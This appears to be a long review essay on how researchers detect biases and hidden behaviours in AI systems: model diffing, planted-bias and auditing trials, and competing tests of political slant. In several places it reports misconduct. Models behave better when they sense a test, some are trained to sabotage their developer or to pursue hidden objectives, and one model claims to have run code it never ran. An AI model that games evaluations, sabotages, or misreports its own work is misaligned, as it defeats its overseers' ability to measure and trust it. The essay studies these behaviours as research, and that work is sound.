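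If a model suspects that both versions of an application are tests, it may take extra care with both, which would make the effect of religion or gender look smaller than it is in real use. If only one version looks artificial, the model's suspicion may itself change the decision. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' edits produced a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, and an application that states the applicant's race for no apparent reason may look just as odd. A system that recognises these tests could seem less biased than one that doesn't, even if the two would treat real applicants the same way.

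Researchers can measure the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by changing only whether the prompt mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate by 27 points, from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's by only 4 points, from 57% to 53%. The difference between the models is just as clear when measured in odds.

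peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Telling a model outright that it is in a benchmark is also a much stronger cue than an odd name on a loan application. But the same line could go in front of half the pairs in a loan or hiring test. If the effect of religion or gender shrank when the line was present, a small effect without it would be weaker evidence that the system is unbiased.

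## Searching for unknown differences, and trials with planted biases

Researchers have to suspect a difference before they can write the edits, the rule or the ambiguous instruction that would expose it. An experiment that varies an applicant's religion will not reveal that one of the two systems also rejects people who write short letters. Even Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search covered only the influences that o3 proposed after reading the applications.

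The alternative is to collect many outputs from both systems and look for patterns that nobody predicted. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that list the changes between two versions of a file.

### From outputs to tested hypotheses

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two automated ways of doing this, both of which need only the systems' outputs. The simpler one relies on language models and ordinary clustering software:

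1. Both systems answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.
2. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. A program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and groups descriptions that have similar meanings. Without the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" might end up in separate groups, and each group would look one-sided.
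4. Gemini turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever system most of the descriptions named, and drops the group if that system accounts for less than 65% of them.
5. Gemini now acts as a judge. It reads each pair of answers in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. It doesn't know which system wrote which answer, or which system the hypothesis names. The program drops hypotheses that the verdicts contradict.
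6. The judge repeats the test on 500 held-out prompts, which played no part in forming the hypotheses.

The held-out prompts are necessary because the earlier steps can produce differences that look convincing even between two copies of the same model. Suppose a group contains 20 descriptions, each equally likely to name either copy. At least 13 of the 20 (65%) will name the same copy in about 26% of groups. With 40 groups, about ten would pass the filter, and the judge would probably confirm them on the original prompts, because they came from the same answers. On new prompts, the judge would pick the predicted copy only about half the time.

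If the judge sees the behaviour in $m$ of $n$ held-out pairs, and attributes it to the predicted system in $k$ of those, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{k}{m}$$

Earlier work used a single score, which amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this hides the important distinction between rare but consistent differences and common but weak ones. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted system, scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted system only 55% of the time.

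The other way of forming hypotheses uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can name many of these features, such as "table formatting". The method analyzes the internal activity of a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes the two systems' answers, not the internal activity of the systems themselves. A program finds the Llama features that are active more often for one system's answers than for the other's, and Gemini then describes those features.

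Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models: Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman, and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses from the simpler method:

| | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
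| Retrained Qwen gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Newer Gemini uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Newer Gemini uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, since 3.4% of 500 pairs is only 17. Some findings can be checked by counting. The share of Gemini answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between the releases, and Qwen's average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68. The sparse autoencoder method missed the change in length.

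The two methods were otherwise about equally accurate, but the simpler one produced broader descriptions. For example, it identified the newer Gemini's use of tables to organize information, where the autoencoder method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. The broader description is usually more useful for learning how a system interprets a task.

Both methods did worse on the Gemini releases, the only pair without a planted difference. Average accuracy there was 63% for the simpler method and 72% for the autoencoder method, compared with over 87% for the retrained models. Since guessing would give 50%, many of the Gemini hypotheses describe weak tendencies.

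Neither method discovered that the retrained Gemma assumes its user is a woman. The assumption did show up when the researchers asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those, fewer than 7% of either version's answers reflected it. An open-ended search therefore still depends on someone choosing prompts that reveal the difference.

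The judge, Gemini, also interpreted similar answers inconsistently. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but Gemini labeled one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral. A judge this inconsistent could easily miss a subtle leaning even with the right prompts.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

Kempf and colleagues report accuracy but do not test each hypothesis for statistical significance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) added such a test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They first group the prompts by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from the original model and 20 from a modified version, then writes one hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model then reads the hypothesis and one held-out answer, without being told which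 model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the modified one. It is 0.5 if the hypothesis is useless and 1 if it separates the two models perfectly.

To allow for the number of hypotheses, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones, here to 5%. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

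$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. With 135 hypotheses, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0004, but the hundredth only has to be below 0.037. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction that Arcuschin and colleagues used, which would require 0.0004 of every hypothesis. It suits an exploratory search, where a few false leads cost little.

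They applied the method to three kinds of modification, with three sets of prompts. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed:

| | Personality statements (of 135) | Unfinished sentences, mostly about people and groups (of 50) | Questions about common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
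| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The results from the edited facts are the best argument for open-ended search. One of the ten edits changed the model's answer for where Abel Seyler died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes/no personality test showed almost no change, and few researchers would have thought to test whether the model mentioned Albania more often.

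The zero for Harry Potter is some evidence that the method does not report false differences. But the two models in that comparison differed, so the zero could also mean that the method missed a real difference. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner test for false alarms.

A hypothesis can pass even if part of it is wrong. One that passed stated that the model trained on reasoning works step by step and stresses ethical limits, while the original model makes contradictory claims and sometimes endorses problematic statements. The rater could have told the two apart by the step-by-step style alone, in which case the hypothesis would have passed even if the part about ethics were wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses combine several differences. Anyone who wants to rely on one part of a hypothesis should test that part separately.

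### Looking inside the models

Two models can give the same answer with very different confidence, and comparing their outputs may miss this. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. It reports that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what a model's further training was for, even on text unrelated to that training. Kempf and colleagues had less success with a similar comparison of the Gemini releases. The largest disagreements were mostly about formatting, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around an equation.

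Researchers with access to the internals of both models can also compare their features directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that they can produce false alarms. Further training may change how a model represents an existing feature, and current tools can wrongly report this as a new feature. Even a feature that really is new may not affect the model's behaviour. The review therefore recommends treating a feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test further.

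These methods are most practical for comparing a model with a modified version of itself. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, which complicates comparing their token probabilities. Outsiders also can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial systems.

### Trials in which the researchers know the answer

When a search finds nothing, either the systems don't differ in any way that matters or the search has failed. Researchers can estimate how often a search fails by planting biases in a model and checking how many the search finds.

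Pope and colleagues planted biases using 36 personas, such as a person interested in music or a supporter of gun rights. They told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as one of these people and compared it with an ordinary copy, using only prompts that concerned the other 35 personas. In all 144 runs, at least one hypothesis named the planted persona.

That criterion is lenient, because each run had up to 35 chances to succeed. If the model that checked for matches wrongly reported a match in 5% of cases, a run would have an 83% chance of succeeding by accident. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to the right persona, which is better evidence. The rate was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because Gemini was reluctant to express it, and a planted bias is hard to find if the model rarely shows it.

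In a harder test, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

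Those rates may be optimistic, since Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing the agents. The agents also relied heavily on the training data and the internal activity, which someone comparing two commercial systems from outside would not have.

Anthropic's other results suggest how much it helps to know what to look for. One agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent, working without a description, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

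Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of challenge from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts.

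The success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one type of model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The agent identified that behaviour in one of 16 runs using only chat and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder.

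None of these rates accounts for false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses about each, so it would also have named ten behaviours for a model that had none. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. With that tool, the success rate fell to 22.3%.

### What unbiased controls add

A trial with planted biases also needs controls that have no planted bias, because a detector that flags everything would find every planted one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher who did not know which versions were saboteurs then studied the results for up to two hours. He classified all five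 correctly.

The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence of sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid it because all five models misbehaved fairly often in minor ways. Similarly, two systems that consistently interpret a rare kind of request differently may have nearly identical average scores.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used more controls but tested training data rather than finished models. Its detector puts a statement of the suspected bias in a model's prompt, checks whether this makes a dataset more probable under the model, and compares the change with the effect of 20 neutral sentences of similar form. It flagged 15 of 24 datasets with a planted bias and none of 12 neutral ones.

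Having no false alarms in 12 controls is good but doesn't prove that the rate is low. With $n$ controls and no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 22% for the 12 neutral datasets and 78% for Treutlein and colleagues' two benign models. The difference matters a great deal if biased datasets are rare. Suppose one dataset in 20 is biased and the detector catches 62.5% of those, as it did in the trial. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, which is roughly what Cho and colleagues' threshold is designed to achieve, 87% of flagged datasets are really biased. If it is 22%, only 13% are.

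The detector also tests only a bias that someone has named, and trying many different statements on one dataset would bring more false alarms.

Cho and colleagues write that stronger biases are easier to detect. This holds for the bias against Muslims, which had the largest effect on models trained on the data and was flagged by the detector in all six of its datasets. But the detector flagged only one of the six datasets with the gender bias, which had the second-largest average effect. A particular detector can therefore miss a bias almost entirely even when it has a substantial effect on a model.

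In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried to recover a planted bias from a dataset without naming it in advance. Their method fits a small internal adjustment that makes a model more likely to produce the data. GPT-4o then reads the adjusted model's answers to neutral questions such as "Who are you?" and guesses the bias. A judge model scored the guesses from 0 to 3 against the truth. Guesses for the biased data were generally accurate, while guesses for unbiased data scored close to zero. In one case, the adjusted model repeated the planted falsehood that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple.

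This success depends on knowing how the bias got there, because the detector looks for a bias of the same mathematical form as the one Morgulis and Hewitt planted. In preliminary experiments, it failed on biases they had planted in another way, and they do not present it as a general method. A natural bias may not have the form the detector looks for.

### From planted biases to natural ones

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on natural behaviours. The researchers compared five models that misbehave only in particular circumstances, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, with five matched controls. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the models from their controls. The researchers then briefly trained each model on examples that openly showed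 the suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its parameters change. When that share was 5%, all five misbehaving models learned their hidden behaviour more readily than the controls did.

They then applied the method to behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. When training could change only a tenth or less of the trainable parameters, the model learned to do this openly much faster than it learned to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, the score for false claims about code reached 64% of its level when every trainable parameter could change, while the scores for the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

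This shows that a detector that works on planted behaviours can also work on a natural one. However, it confirms a behaviour that was already known, because an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen invent results. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour and have unusual control over the model's training.

Many natural biases are probably too weak for the open-ended searches. The hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found shifted decisions by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Suppose one system approves 3.4 points more applications than another, and a judge can recognise an approval perfectly. The AUC is then only 0.517. Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of held-out answers needed to detect an AUC of $0.5 + \Delta$:

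$$N \gtrsim \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{3\Delta^2}$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ and $z_{1-\beta}$ depend on the significance level and the desired chance of success. For a 5% level and an 80% chance, they are 1.645 and 0.842, so the search would need about 7,100 answers to test a single hypothesis. Pope and colleagues used 80 to 400. A targeted experiment with edited inputs needs fewer, because it compares two versions of the same application.

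Planting a bias can also change a model in other ways that make it easier to identify. The Gemma model that assumed a female user also gave shorter, more repetitive and less accurate answers than the original. A detector that only had to identify which of the two models had been altered could have succeeded without detecting the gender assumption. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their benchmark, because narrow training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model, while a natural bias may be more widespread. Control models given similar training on harmless material, like those of Kane and colleagues, reduce this problem.

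A missed planted bias is usually more informative than a detected one. A search that misses a strong planted bias will probably miss weaker natural ones too, but it may also miss those after finding the planted one.

Researchers also normally plant a bias in only one of the models, whereas natural biases may be shared. These trials therefore leave out shared biases, which no comparison of the two models can reveal. A bias in the model that does the searching can also distort the result. Suppose one system judges whether text is "derogatory" by its slurs and the other by its tone, and the model that describes their differences also goes by slurs. It may report that the system that goes by tone overlooks offensive language, and the judge may confirm this on held-out prompts. The report would correctly identify a systematic difference, but it would present a defensible reading of "derogatory"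 as a mistake.

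## Tests of political slant, where neutrality itself is disputed

A judge model that decides by the presence of slurs can make a system that decides by tone look mistaken. Tests of political slant have the same weakness, because each needs a definition of neutrality and people disagree about that definition. Developers, academics and thousands of members of the public have nonetheless compared many systems for slant, so politics is a good case for checking how much a ranking depends on its reference.

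### From questionnaires to realistic requests

Early studies often used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that the results were unstable. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, four of the ten models they tested never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so for only about three quarters of the statements.

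Small changes in wording also moved GPT-3.5 on the map. Asking it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement shifted it by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions. Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, but it stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the map throughout.

Newer models have the same problem. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations. Most leaned libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format each significantly affected the results. When Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

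Users rarely ask a model how strongly it agrees with a statement, so later tests use requests they do make. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in three framings to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran a sample of these on eight models from late 2024. With neutral framing, each model took a single stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, and its stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of those and for or against on the other 111.

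The eight models leaned the same way on most issues. On 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters, all eight models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Comparing two of these models would therefore miss most of their slant, so measuring it requires an outside standard. The three main candidates are equal treatment of opposing requests, a list of faults, and public opinion.

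### Equal help for opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policies and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs, made from nine types of task and 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A system passes a pair if it helps both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence.

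Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six systems, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as similar, though Sonnet failed about 81 pairs and Gemini about 40. These failures are not independent, because each topic has nine pairs.

The percentages don't show which side a system favours. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and only the last counts as a pass. A system that gives conservatives worse help on 5% of pairs therefore gets the same score, 95%, as one that gives progressives worse help on 5%. A system that helps both sides equally badly also passes.

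The systems also ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation), but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so this difference may explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

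Since Anthropic's own model did the grading, the company had GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise had agreed on 85%. Because most pairs pass, the graders would often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. The two graders' overall scores for the systems correlated at 0.86.

Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was polite but never made the requested argument, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude marked such pairs as failures. The two graders had the same rubric but seem to have interpreted "even-handed" differently, so Llama's low score depends partly on Claude's stricter reading.

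### A rubric of faults

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on the model spec's objectivity requirement. The test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. On one topic, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?" and the charged conservative prompt is about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into thinking of children as a curse.

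GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. All of them did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

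That last result may partly reflect the prompts, because the two charged versions of a question differ in more than political slant. On immigration, the liberal version mentions children dying at the border, and the conservative version asks why the army isn't defending the border. If the liberal prompts are more emotional, they could have a larger effect even on a model with no slant.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

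OpenAI tested only its own models, so its results can't rank them against anyone else's. The grader was also one of the models under test. OpenAI checked the grader's scores against its own reference answers, but doesn't report checking them with another company's grader.

### Ratings by the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). People saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

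On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

These ratings measure how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted. Hall accepts this. The researchers argue that this effect does not explain their results, because most of their questions concern value conflicts that facts can't settle, and because people from both parties saw the slant.

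### Why the rankings differ

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) later applied the grading method from Anthropic's test to 11 other models, using 14 topics, 16 languages and Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 81.2% of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini passed 83.7%, although both Claude models had beaten GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. The models, topics and languages changed along with the grader, so the grader may not be the reason for the different ranking.

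Harrison gives the public's ranking of three companies that also appear in both paired tests:

| | Anthropic's test | Amayuelas and colleagues | Public ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 99.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Least slanted |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 89.9% (Grok 4 Fast) | Second most slanted |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 83.7% (GPT-5.4 mini) | Most slanted |

All three rank Google first and OpenAI last of the three companies. They differ mainly on xAI, which almost matches Google on Anthropic's test but ranks near the bottom in the public ratings.

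The definitions of neutrality could explain this. One rated answer, from an Alibaba model, was that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. OpenAI's rubric would probably penalise it for expressing an opinion and covering only one side. Anthropic's test would compare it with the answer to an opposing request, and the system could pass by arguing just as well for keeping the death penalty. So a system can lean to one side when someone asks for its view and still help both sides equally.

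The difference may also come from changes between model versions. The ratings appeared in May 2025, before xAI released Grok 4 and OpenAI released GPT-5. Sunkavalli's audit of essay markers found large changes in severity between versions of one model, and political slant could change similarly. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply all three yardsticks to the same model versions.

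The choice of grader also affects the scores. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9% and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%. The researchers examined 12 pairs on which these two disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these pairs, the system had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one, which GPT-5.4 mini accepted as equal help. GPT-5 was similarly lenient in Anthropic's check, so OpenAI's models may tend to apply this rubric loosely.

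The third grader, Cohere's Command A, passed its own answers 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two graders did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no such favouritism, so self-grading probably doesn't explain Gemini's 99.6%. Their results are also mild evidence that a model can fairly grade models from the same developer, but given Cohere's result, researchers have to check this for each grader.

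The graders disagreed about how often systems fail, but they agreed that all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When the models treated the two sides unequally, they nearly always gave better help to the side in favour. On those three topics, that side is usually the left-wing one, which fits the left-leaning slant that the public saw. It is not always left-wing across the full set, since the topics also include "security measures" and "defense operations".

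Graders like these cannot replace ratings from the public. Hall says that AI models can't yet predict accurately how users will perceive an answer. Every AI grader could therefore rate a system as neutral while the people who use it still see it as slanted.

### Models from different countries

All three yardsticks focus on American politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, with prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and rated the writer's likely opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its description of Snowden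 as neutral.

The largest differences were mostly predictable. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both the prompt language and the model's country of origin, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they examined each separately.

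The regional averages are based on few models. The group from Arab countries, which stood out most, contained only two models, with 9 and 30 billion parameters, while several American models had hundreds of billions. The title also overstates the evidence, because the study did not examine what caused the differences.

Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive values such as equality and environmentalism. xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok. These results nearly reverse the public ratings, in which Google looked the most neutral and OpenAI the furthest left.

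Both results may be right, because describing a historical figure is a different task from answering a question about the death penalty. But in Buyl and colleagues' study, each model rated its own descriptions, so Gemini may have written more warmly about progressive figures, or it may only have rated similar text as warmer. Having one model rate all the descriptions would have removed that uncertainty.

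*Poli-Bias* (2026) isolates the effect of the country more directly by giving models legally equivalent conflicts that involve different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba treated the countries least equally. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding pairs with a refusal or a rejected premise substantially reduced their bias scores, so much of the difference came from whether they discussed a scenario at all, and less from how they analysed the law.

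### The same model in another language or account

Language can matter more than the choice of model. Amayuelas and colleagues also had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutrally, in every language. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the passages for the position from those against it, then used it to measure where the neutral ones fell between the two. Because each model's own passages set both ends of its scale, the researchers did not have to define the centre.

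About 88% of the variation in these scores was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Language, including its interaction with topic, explained about 7%, and the model only about 1%. Changing the language moved the scores of neutral passages by 0.284 points on average, swapping one word of the prompt for a near-synonym moved them by 0.163, and changing the model moved them by 0.085. A difference between one passage from each of two systems is therefore very weak evidence that the systems' slants differ.

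The small effect of the model needs some caution, because the method can miss the kind of difference that shows up in the public ratings. If everything one model writes is further to the left, including its cases for and against, its neutral passages will still fall in the middle of its own scale. The effect of language may partly come from the translations, because each language had only one translation.

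A system may also adapt to its user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an experiment with 160 Americans in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. ChatGPT answered the same questions four times on each participant's account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which setting had produced it.

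With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This is a small effect, and the results are preliminary. The researchers asked every question twice in each setting and found that answers differed more between settings than within one. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Tests that send prompts directly to a model, with no user history, can't detect slant that depends on that history.

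### Whether neutrality is possible

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible. An answer that seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, and the political spectrum has no neutral point because even a moderate view is a political position. Developers also make many choices about data and design, any of which can introduce bias.

Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is a good aim. They draw on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a democracy should let opposing views compete instead of suppressing their differences. On this view, it is healthy for models to have different slants, as long as no single model dominates. Buyl and colleagues warn that governments could abuse rules that enforce neutrality, and prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices behind a model's slant.

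The usual reply is that a system can come closer to neutrality without reaching it. The best evidence comes from the public ratings. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, people rated the answers less slanted and better. If Democrats and Republicans both think an answer leans left, a small move to the right brings it closer to neutral by both standards, even if they disagree about the exact centre. The reply is weaker where the two groups disagree about whether there is a slant. Republicans saw one in a company's models that Democrats did not, and correcting it for Republicans could make those models look right-leaning to Democrats.

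Balance can also be the wrong goal. Hall notes that some facts or principles may matter more than how slanted an answer seems, and Harrison adds that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. Few people would want a balanced essay on domestic violence, one of the issues in IssueBench. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are open to debate, just as Guerdan and colleagues' framework requires someone to decide which readings are "reasonable".

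### What US procurement rules ask for

The dispute has commercial consequences. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

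Hall objected in an essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that tells agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its limits, and instructions for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance does not set a passing score for models on any test of slant.

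None of the three tests could show that a vendor complies with the whole rule, because the rule partly concerns the developer's intent. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business, for *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that their research assesses how users perceive models, not the motives of AI companies. Paired requests and rubrics measure only outputs. A model that leans left because of its training data could get the same score on all three tests as one whose developer wanted it to lean left, but only the second would clearly break the rule against building in partisan judgments.

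## Human judges as the reference, and biases that systems share

When a task has no ground truth, people can still supply a distribution of judgments to compare systems with, as the public did for political slant. If 70 of 100 readers call a comment derogatory and 30 call it harmless, a system that calls it derogatory agrees with 70% of them. No system could agree with more, so the 70% doesn't mean the system is wrong 30% of the time. It is fairer to compare the system's agreement with people to how well people agree with one another.

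### The alternative annotator test

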